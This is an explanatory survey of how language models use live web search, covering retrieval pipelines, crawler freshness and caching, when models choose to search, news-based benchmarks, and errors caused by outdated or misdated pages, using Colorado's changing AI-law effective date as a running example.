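# Live web search as a knowledge source for language models: freshness, reliability and the screening of retrieved pages

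## How web search supplies a language model with knowledge

Web search lets a language model answer from text outside its training data. A model learns from a fixed collection of documents that ends at a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, do not update as the world changes. A system with web search searches for pages relevant to the question, adds their text to the model's input and has the model write its answer from them. The general name for answering from documents fetched for the question is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

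A language model's knowledge has gaps, most obviously in recent events but also in obscure facts. In March 2022 VentureBeat described a writing tool from You.com that still named Donald Trump as president. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training dated from the summer of 2020. OpenAI noted in its account of an early search system that GPT-3 tended to "hallucinate", or make up plausible statements, when a task needed obscure knowledge of the real world.

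Colorado's law on artificial intelligence is a good example because its effective date kept changing. According to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the original law, SB 24-205, in May 2024, and a special session in 2025 delayed its effective date from February 2026 to June. Polis then signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new effective date was January 1, 2027, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave in *A view from DC* in late November.

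Suppose a user asks on May 21, a week after the signing, when Colorado's AI law takes effect. A model whose training data ended before the 2025 special session has learned that the date is February 2026, and one whose data ended early in 2026 has learned that it is June 30. Both dates are wrong, and retraining would help only until the next change.

### From the question to a cited answer

In most current products, the model decides whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, lists the kinds of request that call for a search (news, prices, facts about people or organizations that may have changed) and the kinds that do not (established facts, mathematics, creative writing). An effective date looks like an established fact but can change, and a model that has learned June 30 may have no sign that the date has moved. If it answers from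 memory, the later steps cannot correct the error. Developers can instruct the model to search more readily, and OpenAI keeps an older interface in which the model always searches before it replies.

In the simplest arrangement, which Microsoft recommends for quick lookups, the system sends the user's own words to the search tool as the query and passes the top-ranked results to the model. A model can also write the query itself. In Anthropic's worked example, it turns a question about Claude Shannon's birth into "claude shannon birth date". In the Colorado case, the phrase "Colorado's AI law" matches months of articles about June 30 as well as it matches the few about the new statute. A search for "SB 26-189 effective date" would do much better, but the model first has to find the bill number in an earlier round of results. This is one reason systems allow repeated searches. Anthropic estimates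 that looking up a single fact takes one to three searches and comparing several things takes ten or more.

When a query arrives, the search engine consults an index, which is a stored, searchable copy of pages it collected earlier, rather than the live web. It collects these pages by crawling, which means fetching them automatically by following links and revisiting known addresses. If the crawler has not revisited the Colorado legislature's site since May 14, the index still holds the old text. The engine ranks the matching pages by its own criteria and returns a list. In Anthropic's tool, each entry has an address, a title, a date of last update and some content for the model to read.

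Titles and short descriptions are a poor basis for an answer because they can contradict the page itself. The Tech Times article appeared on June 8, more than three weeks after the signing. Its title gives June 30 as the date the law takes effect, and the publisher's description for search listings gives an enforcement deadline "in 22 days". But the article's second sentence calls that deadline "effectively dead", and the third gives the correct date, January 1, 2027.

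Many systems therefore fetch the page. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can open a page and search it for a phrase. *Web search*, OpenAI's guide for agent developers, also describes a "cached" mode that uses only saved content, so fetching a page does not always involve the live web.

A fetched web page arrives as code for a browser, with menus, links and advertisements around the article, so a program has to extract the text. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how an early OpenAI system did this. One tool reduced the page to its main content and another turned that into plain text. PDF files went through a converter, written descriptions replaced images, and file types the system could not handle produced an error message. Legal text can be extracted cleanly and still be out of date. For example, the Colorado General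 Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* on the new law's effective date replaces two lines on page 28 of the printed bill, so a system that fetches the earlier printing gets the superseded wording.

Whole pages are often too long for the model's input or contain too much irrelevant text, so the system selects excerpts. In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) split pages averaging 2,056 words into six-sentence paragraphs and ranked them by how well their words matched the question. Newer Claude models can write and run a small program that filters the search results before they enter the input. Any such selection can leave out relevant information. The Colorado amendment gives January 1, 2027 in one subsection, and the next lists several provisions that take effect upon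 passage. If an excerpt ends after the first subsection, it supplies the general date without these exceptions.

Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. A citation in Anthropic's tool contains the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text. OpenAI separates the citations in the answer from the full list of pages the model consulted, which is often longer. Citations let a reader check whether a page supports a sentence, but not whether the page is correct. For example, an answer that gave the date as June 30 and linked to the Tech Times headline would match its source but still be wrong.

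### Two early systems

*Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì et al., 2023) distinguishes systems that fetch documents for every prompt from more active ones in which the model writes its own queries, such as Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot. Unlike those two chatbots, WebGPT could also move from page to page.

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question, the part of the page in view and a summary of its earlier actions, and it replied with one command. It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing through a search API (a paid interface that lets programs use a search engine), follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage or stop. It then wrote its answer from the quotes. GPT-3 learned the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used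 most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers and kept the one that the second model scored highest.

On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, human judges preferred this system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that play on common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 without search but worse than humans. The system still sometimes quoted from what the team called "highly unreliable sources". When asked whether dreams and wishes bring success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues thought that its usual preference for better sources came partly from Bing's filtering.

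Lazaridou and colleagues, at DeepMind, found that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, could use search results without any such training. They used few-shot prompting. The input began with 15 worked examples, each containing a piece of evidence, a question and an answer, and Gopher continued the pattern. The system sent each question to Google word for word, took the top 20 pages and kept the 50 passages that best matched the question. Gopher then wrote four answers from each passage, giving 200 candidates.

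It then had to choose one. The simplest rule takes the answer $a$ to which Gopher assigns the highest probability given the question $q$ and a passage $d$, written $p(a \mid q, d)$. Another rule, modeled on earlier RAG work, adds up the support from all the passages and weights each by its relevance to the question:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} p(d_i \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, d_i)$$

This was the weakest of the three more elaborate scores the team tried, probably because its relevance weights came from simple word matching. A score that combined several probabilities did better than the simplest rule on all four tests. One of these was $p(q \mid d, a)$, the probability of the question given the passage and the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

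| Test | No search | Google passages, simplest rule | Google passages, combined score | Correct passages supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (mostly single facts) | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with hidden steps) | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 |

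On Natural Questions, the 50 passages contained the answer for 85% of the questions, but the system gave it for only 38.4%, so it failed more often at using the right text than at finding it. With one passage and one attempt, search raised the score only from 21.7% to 23.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from reading many passages and choosing well among the answers. Search also let a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters and five passages per question, beat the larger Gopher working without search. Current models read far better than Gopher did, so the absolute figures are mainly of historical interest.

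Gopher's training data ended in November 2020, which allowed a direct test of new knowledge. On 80 questions about facts from 2021 and later, search raised the score from 15.8% to 22.4%. The difference is about five questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The score with search was also below the 28.1% the same system scored on the full set of questions. Lazaridou and colleagues suspected that what the model had learned in training conflicted with what it found in the passages. The Colorado question presents the same conflict, with June 30 in the parameters and January 1 on the page.

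The team relied on Google's safeguards to screen out bad content and expected problems with misinformation. VentureBeat, reporting on the work, warned that search results "can be gamed" and that ranking gives search companies a lot of power over what models answer. It noted that Pinterest had used a quirk of Google's image search in 2020 to bring up more of its own content. Nobody had yet measured how often such tactics affected models' answers.

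Search has since become a standard part of AI products. Anthropic offers it for all its models, and developers can add it to OpenAI's models with a single setting.

### Three sources of pages

WebGPT and the DeepMind system both depended on another company's index. Lazaridou and colleagues attributed this choice to the difficulty of building and maintaining an index of the whole web. A developer who wants more control can use a crawl snapshot, which is a dated, downloadable collection of crawled pages, such as a release of the public web archive Common Crawl. The other option is a self-maintained index, whose contents, updates and ranking the developer controls.

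| | Commercial search API | Crawl snapshot | Self-maintained index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update delay | Depends on the engine's crawl | Grows daily until the next release | Depends on the developer's crawl |
| Coverage | Broad; the engine chooses | Broad but partial; the publisher of the snapshot chooses | As wide as the developer can afford |
| Control over ranking | Very little | Full, but the developer must build the search system | Full |
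| Control over content | Filters by site | The developer can remove pages but must look elsewhere for newer ones | The developer can add, refresh and remove pages |
| Cost | A fee per search ($10 per 1,000 with Anthropic's tool, plus charges for the text) | Storage, processing and a search system | The same, plus constant crawling |
| Repeatability | Low; pages and ranking both change | High; the files stay the same | High if the developer keeps dated copies |

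A snapshot from April 2026 cannot contain the act that the governor signed in May, no matter how well the developer ranks its pages. An index that the developer maintains has the new date if its crawler visited the right page after the signing. With a search API, the search engine must have crawled that page since the signing and must rank it high enough for the model to read, and the developer controls neither step.

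Repeatability matters most to researchers. Lazaridou and colleagues warned that their results could change over time if Google changed its ranking or if new pages gave more direct answers. They promised to publish the URLs Google had returned, but this helps only partly because the text at a URL can also change.

### Search agents and fixed collections

A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for and which results to read. WebGPT was an early example. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts search agents with the usual form of RAG, where the documents come from a static, well-curated collection under local control.

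A law firm's folder of statutes is one such collection. It can be out of date. If nobody at the firm replaces SB 24-205 in May, the system will keep giving the date as June 30. But somebody chose every document in the folder, outsiders cannot easily add one, and the same question will bring up the same text tomorrow.

Pages on the open web change without notice, and anyone can publish a new one. The search engine chooses among the statute, last winter's news stories and articles with stale headlines by secret rules. Dong and colleagues attribute the loss of control to the size and rapid change of the index and to the secrecy of the ranking. Both problems also affect models that are not agents. The DeepMind system, which sent every question to Google unchanged, was open to the same bad pages. An agent can search again when two pages give different dates, but its own queries can also lead it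 to pages that no developer foresaw.

Site filters narrow the difference between web search and a vetted collection. OpenAI lets a developer name up to 100 permitted sites. For this one question, permitting only the Colorado legislature's site comes close to using a vetted collection, but it excludes all other sites. The search provider still determines which of the legislature's pages comes first and how old the copy in its index is.

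## How long a change on the web takes to reach an answer

Before a model can tell a user that Colorado's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, someone has to publish the new date, a crawler has to fetch the page, and the search engine has to add the fetched copy to its index. Any older copy that the AI company has stored also has to expire. The model then has to run a search and, if the results contain both June 30 and January 1, pick the right date. The steps before the search take anywhere from minutes to months, or longer if the index comes from a public snapshot such as Common Crawl, where the change can't appear until the next release. Even when the index is up to date, the model can fail to search or pick the wrong date.

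### Freshness and age

In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out how much of the delay comes from the crawler. Their Stanford group stored 42 million web pages, which Google used before the search engine became commercial. They defined a stored copy's freshness as 1 while it matches the live page and 0 while it doesn't. Averaged over time, freshness is the probability that the copy matches the live page when somebody consults it.

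Suppose a page changes at random, $\lambda$ times a day on average, and the chance of a change in the next hour does not depend on when the last one happened. (Mathematicians call this a Poisson process.) The probability that the page has not changed $t$ days after a visit is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the crawler returns every $\tau$ days, a query is equally likely to arrive at any moment between two visits, so the average freshness is

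$$F = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}}{\lambda\tau}.$$

For a page that changes once a week on average, $\lambda = 1/7$. Daily visits give a freshness of about 0.93. With visits every 30 days, freshness falls to about 0.23, so more than three queries in four get an outdated copy. Visiting a page as often as it changes gives only 0.63, partly because the page can change several times between two visits and not at all between the next two. A freshness of 0.8 requires a little over two visits per change, or one every 3.2 days for this page.

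Freshness makes no distinction between a copy that went out of date an hour ago and one that did so last year. Cho and Garcia-Molina therefore defined a second measure, age, which is zero while the copy is current and afterwards counts the time since the first change the crawler missed. At $t$ days after a visit the expected age is $t - (1 - e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, and the average over the whole interval is

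$$A = \frac{\tau}{2} - \frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}}{\lambda^2\tau}.$$

With visits every 30 days, the copy of the page that changes weekly has an average age of 15 − 7 + 1.6, or about 9.6 days. With daily visits, the average is about half an hour. These averages count fresh copies as having an age of zero, and in the 30-day case the outdated copies alone are about 12.5 days behind on average.

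Both formulas assume that a page enters the index as soon as the crawler fetches it. If processing takes $d$ days, each copy is already $d$ days old when it enters the index, and freshness is multiplied by $e^{-\lambda d}$. One day of processing lowers the freshness of 0.93 above to 0.81. New pages can wait much longer, because the crawler first has to find a link to them. Cho and Garcia-Molina cited a study from the 1990s in which popular search engines took up to six months to index a new page.

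The assumption of random changes fit their own data well. They crawled about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999, and among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted distribution. But the formula describes averages, and a legislature's website changes in bursts that follow its calendar. The calculation is simpler for a single event on a known date. A crawler that visits the Colorado bill's page every 30 days has a 7 in 30 chance of having returned between the signing on May 14 and the user's question on May 21.

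### Which pages to revisit

A crawler can't visit every page every day, so it has to divide a limited number of visits among them. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that visiting every page equally often can give a fresher index than the obvious policy of visiting pages in proportion to how often they change.

They explained the result with an example of two pages. One changes nine times a day and the other once a day, each at an unknown moment within its interval, and the crawler can make only one visit. If it visits the slow page at midday, there is a one-half chance that the page has already changed. If it has, the new copy stays correct for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. If the crawler visits the fast page in the middle of one of its nine intervals, the chance is the same, but the new copy stays correct for only an eighteenth of a day. The expected gain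 is then 1/36 of a day, one-ninth as much.

The effect remains when visits are plentiful. Suppose the crawler has ten visits a day and both pages change at random at these rates. Nine visits to the fast page and one to the slow page give an average freshness of 0.63. Five visits to each page give 0.69. Seven to the fast page and three to the slow page, which is close to the best possible split, give 0.71.

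The same reasoning works for any number of pages. Let $r = \lambda\tau$ be the expected number of changes between visits, and write $F(r)$ for the freshness formula. Under proportional visiting, every page has the same $r$, so the freshness of the whole index is $F(r)$. Under equal visiting, $r$ varies between pages, but its average equals that shared value. Because $F$ drops steeply at first and then flattens, the average of $F(r)$ across pages is at least $F$ at the average $r$. Equal visiting therefore keeps the index at least as fresh, and strictly fresher if the pages change at different rates.

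The best schedule can involve never revisiting some pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina considered five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with a total of five visits a day to divide among them. They calculated that the best schedule makes 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 daily visits to the first four pages and none to the fifth. A schedule that minimizes average age visits all five, from 0.84 times a day for the page that changes least often to 1.09 for the one that changes most often, because the age of a page that is never revisited grows without limit.

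This calculation treats all pages as equally important. Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, gave each page a weight $\mu_i$ for how often people request it. For a crawler that makes its visits at random times, the best visiting rate is

$$\rho_i = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_i\lambda_i}{\theta}} - \lambda_i,$$

or zero if this is negative. The constant $\theta$ is whatever value makes the visits add up to the crawler's budget. A page gets no visits if its popularity divided by its rate of change is at or below $\theta$. A busy news homepage can earn frequent visits despite its constant changes, while an obscure page that changes just as often gets none. In simulations, a fixed timetable based on these rates achieved 99% of the best possible result.

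It is sensible for a search engine to make the fewest visits to fast-changing pages that few people request. This schedule suits language models less well, because they most need search for obscure facts.

### Notices from websites

Site owners can tell search engines which pages have changed. A sitemap is a file that lists a site's pages, often with the date each last changed, and crawlers use it to decide what to fetch again. With IndexNow, a protocol that Microsoft and Yandex launched in 2021, a site sends the addresses of changed pages to participating search engines. In both cases, the search engine still decides whether and when to visit.

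The potential savings are large. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that have not changed. But the team, most of whom work at Google, found the notices unreliable in a 2019 dataset of 18.5 million addresses that another group had crawled intensively for two weeks. Only 4% of the addresses came with notices, although these pages made up 26% of the total when weighted by importance. Among pages whose sitemaps the earlier group had treated as perfect, fewer than a fifth of the notices corresponded to a real change, and fewer than half of the changes came with a notice. Part of the reason is that there is no agreed definition of a change, so a site may announce a corrected typo or a new advertisement that a search engine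 would ignore.

A crawler can still make use of poor notices if it discounts them. Let $\alpha$ be the rate of changes that come without a notice, $p$ the share of notices that are genuine, and $n$ the number of notices since the last visit $t$ days ago. The probability that the stored copy is still fresh is then

$$P(\text{fresh}) = e^{-\alpha t}\,(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose half the changes to the page that changes weekly come with a notice and a fifth of its notices are genuine, which is slightly better than the figures above. After three days without a notice, the copy is fresh with probability 0.81. A single notice lowers this to 0.65. A crawler with no access to notices would also estimate 0.65 after three days, so one notice of this quality is only weak evidence that the copy is out of date.

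### Stored copies inside AI products

AI companies also keep their own copies of web pages. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested this between September and November 2026 with pages on their own web servers. They put codes that no model could guess in each page, asked a service for one code and later asked it for a different code on the same page. If the second answer was correct and the server's log contained no new request, the service had reused a stored copy.

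OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused pages fetched for one customer to answer questions from others. They largely ignored Cache-Control, an instruction that sites use to limit how long others may reuse a copy. After a page changed, their answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more, and users could not see how old the copy was. This delay is a modest problem for a page that changes weekly, since a day-old copy is still correct 87% of the time, but it matters much more for breaking news and corrections to harmful mistakes.

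The services also stored failed fetches, so a page that was unavailable when a service first tried to fetch it could stay out of answers after its owner had repaired it. None of the services read text that a page displays only by running JavaScript (program code that executes in the reader's browser), so a legislature that loads effective dates this way could update them promptly without affecting the answers. xAI also read only the first half megabyte of a page.

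Developers sometimes also store search results and finished answers to save time and money. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system that sorts questions into five classes by how quickly their answers expire. Policy facts, which change over weeks to months, belong to a slow class, while traffic and weather change so fast that the system never stores them. Each class has a half-life $h$, and the chance that a stored page is out of date after $t$ days is $1 - 2^{-t/h}$. The system assumes that answers expire faster than pages, so for answers it raises the probability of still being current, $2^{-t/h}$, to the power of 1.5. With a half-life of 30 days, a page stored for a week has a 15% chance of being out of date, and an answer has a 22% chance. Because these classes are based on past rates of change, they can't be used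 to detect a specific new change, such as a law that a governor signed this morning.

### Whether the model searches

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Wired called such answers expected behavior because the model's knowledge cutoff was September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University rejected this explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the system decides inconsistently when to search. One repeated question is weak evidence for that conclusion, and far more coverage existed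 by the second test, but the knowledge cutoff cannot explain the different answers because it was the same both times.

Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots use undisclosed automated rules to decide which questions need a search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged one question as "likely fraud" and so dedicated fewer resources to it. Perplexity's answer suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen "likely originate from misinformation". Besides being outdated, such an answer encourages the user to distrust accurate news reports. The Tow Center argued that a company that advertises live search should treat such a failure as a product defect.

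In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) measured how common the problem is. The current version reports August 2026 tests of two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models with their built-in search tools. The tests used 783 questions about fixed facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs and 288 questions about facts that changed afterwards, such as who currently runs a company. Kale let each model search at most twice per question and did not tell it to search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a separate pipeline built on Google Search for comparison.

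| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Newer facts, built-in search | Newer facts, Google pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 88.1 |

On the newer facts, GPT-5 mini searched for 87.5% of the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 91%. Most of their errors came after a search. GPT-5 mini got about 91 questions wrong and skipped the search on only 36, so it had searched for at least 55 of the questions it got wrong. Claude Haiku had searched for at least 87 of its 113. Kale attributes most failures to poor queries and poor choice of sources. The Google pipeline's much better scores show that the answers were available on the web.

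The questions about older facts were supposed to need no search, but GPT-5 mini could answer barely half of them correctly without it. Searching was therefore reasonable, which made these questions a weak test of whether models avoid unnecessary searches. GPT-5 mini made 844 searches for the 783 questions. When a first search failed, a second rarely helped, and all the models became overconfident once they had search available. Kale also tried a simple rule on these questions, which allowed a search only when the model had reported low confidence in its answer from memory. Accuracy peaked well before the rule allowed a search for every question.

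The wording of a question has a large effect on whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compares questions that contain a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", with questions that do not. All of them required knowledge the models did not have. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of the questions with a cue and 77–82% of those without. Mistral Small searched on 34% and 2%, respectively. The researchers defined the cues after seeing the results and detected them with a crude method, but the gap is wide. Kale's newer questions use words like "currently", so the search rates there may be higher than for ordinary questions such as "When does Colorado's AI law take effect?", which has no time cue.

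Searching for every question would avoid this problem but cause another. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that had an answer, but less likely to say when a question had no answer, for example because it rested on a false premise. Needless searching was most pronounced in reasoning models and when the search results were poor.

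### Tests with recent news

It is hard to tell how well a model searches if it can answer the questions without searching. FreshQA, a set of 600 questions released in 2023, was designed to avoid this problem with questions whose answers change over time. But the answers have changed too slowly and predictably for the test to keep its value. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that, without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of FreshQA correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 47.4% correctly even on the fast-changing questions.

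LiveNewsBench draws its questions from recent news, and its researchers plan to replace them every quarter. An automated process takes major events from Wikipedia's daily news summaries and collects articles about each event from about 100 reputable outlets. GPT-5.1 then writes a question and an answer that require facts from more than one article. One example asks how long a state of emergency in Guatemala lasted and which official stood beside the president when he announced it. GPT-5.1 answers each question again from the articles, and the process discards questions where the two answers disagree. One of the researchers then checked questions by hand, rejecting about 15%, until 200 had passed. These covered events in November and December 2025.

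The table shows the percentage of correct answers for several models in the researchers' own search system. The models could open up to five pages per question.

| Model | No search | At most 1 search | At most 5 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 48.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 53.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 62.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 29.5 | 60.5 |
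| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 22.0 | 49.5 |

Some of the correct answers without search were good guesses. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several models named the CIA because of its history of covert operations. Part of the gain from extra searches is also an artifact, because some open models failed the task by breaking the rules when they had only one search. Still, the large gap between the results with no search and with five searches leaves little doubt that these models can find news they have never seen.

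The surrounding system matters as much as the model. GPT-5.2 rose from 74% to 90% with OpenAI's search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues did not control how many searches these services made, and neither company discloses enough to explain the difference. In the researchers' own system, every model searched more often than it opened a page, so the models often relied on the short extracts in the search results. Relying on these extracts is risky when a headline is out of date, as with the Tech Times article on Colorado.

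The benchmark deliberately leaves out questions whose answers might change. It tests whether a model can find a new fact. The Colorado question is harder in one respect, because the old answer is also on the web, on many more pages than the new one.

### Old and new pages together

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *HoH*. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, picked out sentences whose facts had changed and had a language model write a question for each change. This gave 96,124 questions with both a current and an outdated answer, and they tested models on 10,000 of them. They told the models the current date, labeled each passage with the time of its last change and instructed the models to prefer the newest information.

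The table compares two sets of three passages. The first contains the current passage and two on a similar subject that do not answer the question. In the second, an outdated passage replaces one of those two. In the remaining cases, the model responded that it did not know.

| Model | Current + 2 irrelevant: right | Wrong | Current + outdated + 1 irrelevant: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
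| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

A single outdated passage tripled the largest model's errors, and the smaller models did worse. Irrelevant passages did little damage by comparison, and increasing their number from two to six raised the largest model's error rate by less than half a percentage point. When the search returned neither the current nor the outdated passage, the models tended to reply that they did not know, but when it returned only the outdated one, they often gave the old answer confidently.

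The order of the passages also mattered, and its effect differed between models. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.4% right with the newest passage first and 73.5% with the oldest first. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the oldest first, getting 63.9% right, against 41.4% with the newest first. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem with one sorting rule for every model.

The search engine in these experiments also could not filter out old pages without losing some current ones. Without any preference for newer documents, its top five results contained an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. When Ouyang and colleagues made it rank older documents lower, those figures fell to 50% and 70%. Real search results may be easier to sort, because the outdated documents here were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles and nearly identical to the current ones, whereas old news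 stories usually differ more from new ones. The models are also old and fairly small by current standards, so their error rates are a poor guide to how today's best systems would perform.

More recent work suggests that the weakness persists in some models. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) examines agents that look up facts stored in a memory. The researchers took sets of retrieved statements that included a correction and replaced an unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the same fact. Both models they tested, from the Qwen family, became less accurate, and whenever the replacement turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had chosen the obsolete value. But the corrections were invented, while the obsolete values often agreed with what the models had learned in training. The models may therefore have favored the familiar answer, as Lazaridou and colleagues suspected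 of Gopher, rather than the older text. Either way, a model that reads both dates may give a user the outdated June 30, because that date appeared both in its training and in a retrieved page.

Search can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly from memory. For example, a model trained late in 2026 could have learned the January date, but then retrieve a news story from March and change its answer to June 30. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) proposes measuring how often an authentic but outdated document changes a right answer to a wrong one, counting only questions that the model answers correctly from memory. A second measure compares how much the model relies on the same document at a time when it was valid and at a time when it no longer was. A model that relies on it equally in both cases is ignoring dates.

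### Why a page's date can mislead

The date on a page is often a poor guide to the age of its contents, so preferring the page with the latest date is not a reliable remedy. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, which studies forecasting tests where a model predicts an event that has already happened, using only pages from before a cutoff date. For each of 393 forecasting questions, they asked Google for pages published before the question opened. Of the 38,879 pages retrieved, 33% contained information from after that date. DuckDuckGo's results were about as bad. The share was 46% for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, as expected, since older pages have had more time to change. These figures are approximate because a language model labeled the pages, and its labels exactly matched human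 labels in 76% of a sample.

A page can be more current than its date suggests. A database of missile tests carried a publication date of 2017 but included launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had not changed, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A system that prefers recent dates would have ranked all three pages too low. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a search engine may have no record of when a page first appeared.

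Dates can also make old text look new. Some site owners fix a typo or adjust the formatting to reset the "last updated" line, because search engines often rank recent pages higher. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether language models also favor passages with recent dates when they rank search results. Seven models each ranked 100 passages per query. The researchers then gave the passages invented publication dates, one year apart, from 1926 for the passage in first place to 2025 for the one in last place, and had the models rank them again.

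All seven models ranked passages higher when they had newer dates. The average date of the top ten rose by between 0.8 and 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. This shift is modest, since ranking only by date would have raised the average by 90 years, but individual passages moved by as many as 95 places. Larger models were generally less affected. In a separate test with pairs of equally relevant passages, putting a newer date on the passage a model had rejected reversed its choice in up to 25% of cases on average. Preferring the newer of two equally relevant passages is reasonable, but it is also risky because anyone can put a false date on a page. The models tested, from GPT-3.5 to Qwen2.5-72B, date from 2024 or earlier.

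Even accurate page dates would not settle the Colorado question. The Tech Times headline that gives June 30 is newer than the law that replaced that date, so a system that read only headlines and trusted the newest page would choose the wrong date. A system that followed the majority of pages could reject the newest page just after a change, when most of the web still repeats the old answer.

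## Relying on someone else's search engine

A model can miss the right page even when the search index has no outdated copies. Many pages match a question about Colorado's AI law, but the search engine returns perhaps ten of them in ranked order, and the model may open only the first five. A developer who buys results from another company therefore depends on how that company selects and ranks pages, and has little power to inspect or correct those choices.

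### What the developer gives up

Search companies keep the details of their ranking secret, partly because site owners would use them to push their own pages up the list. The developer sees the order of the results but not the reasons for it. If the engine returns ten results and the legislature's page ranks eleventh, behind ten news stories from the spring, the developer can reorder the stories but can't recover the missing page. Rewording the query or restricting it to certain sites may help, but only if someone suspects that a page is missing.

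Commercial search rankings are also designed for people, who skim the titles and open one or two pages, so the first few places matter most. A model can read every result in full and benefits from reading many. In DeepMind's experiments with Gopher, most of the gain from search came from using 50 passages instead of one. But according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, Google removed a setting in September 2025 that had returned 100 results at once, so a program now needs ten requests to collect the same list.

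Engines also adjust results to the searcher's apparent location, which helps a person looking for a restaurant but is less useful to a program on a rented server. In a support ticket from November 2026, Inference Co-op, a small chat service for members, reported that Bing returned irrelevant, localized results to its server in Geneva. Some companies now sell search designed for models. Brave (2026), which makes a web browser and runs its own search engine, offers a service for AI agents called LLM Context alongside what it calls "search for humans".

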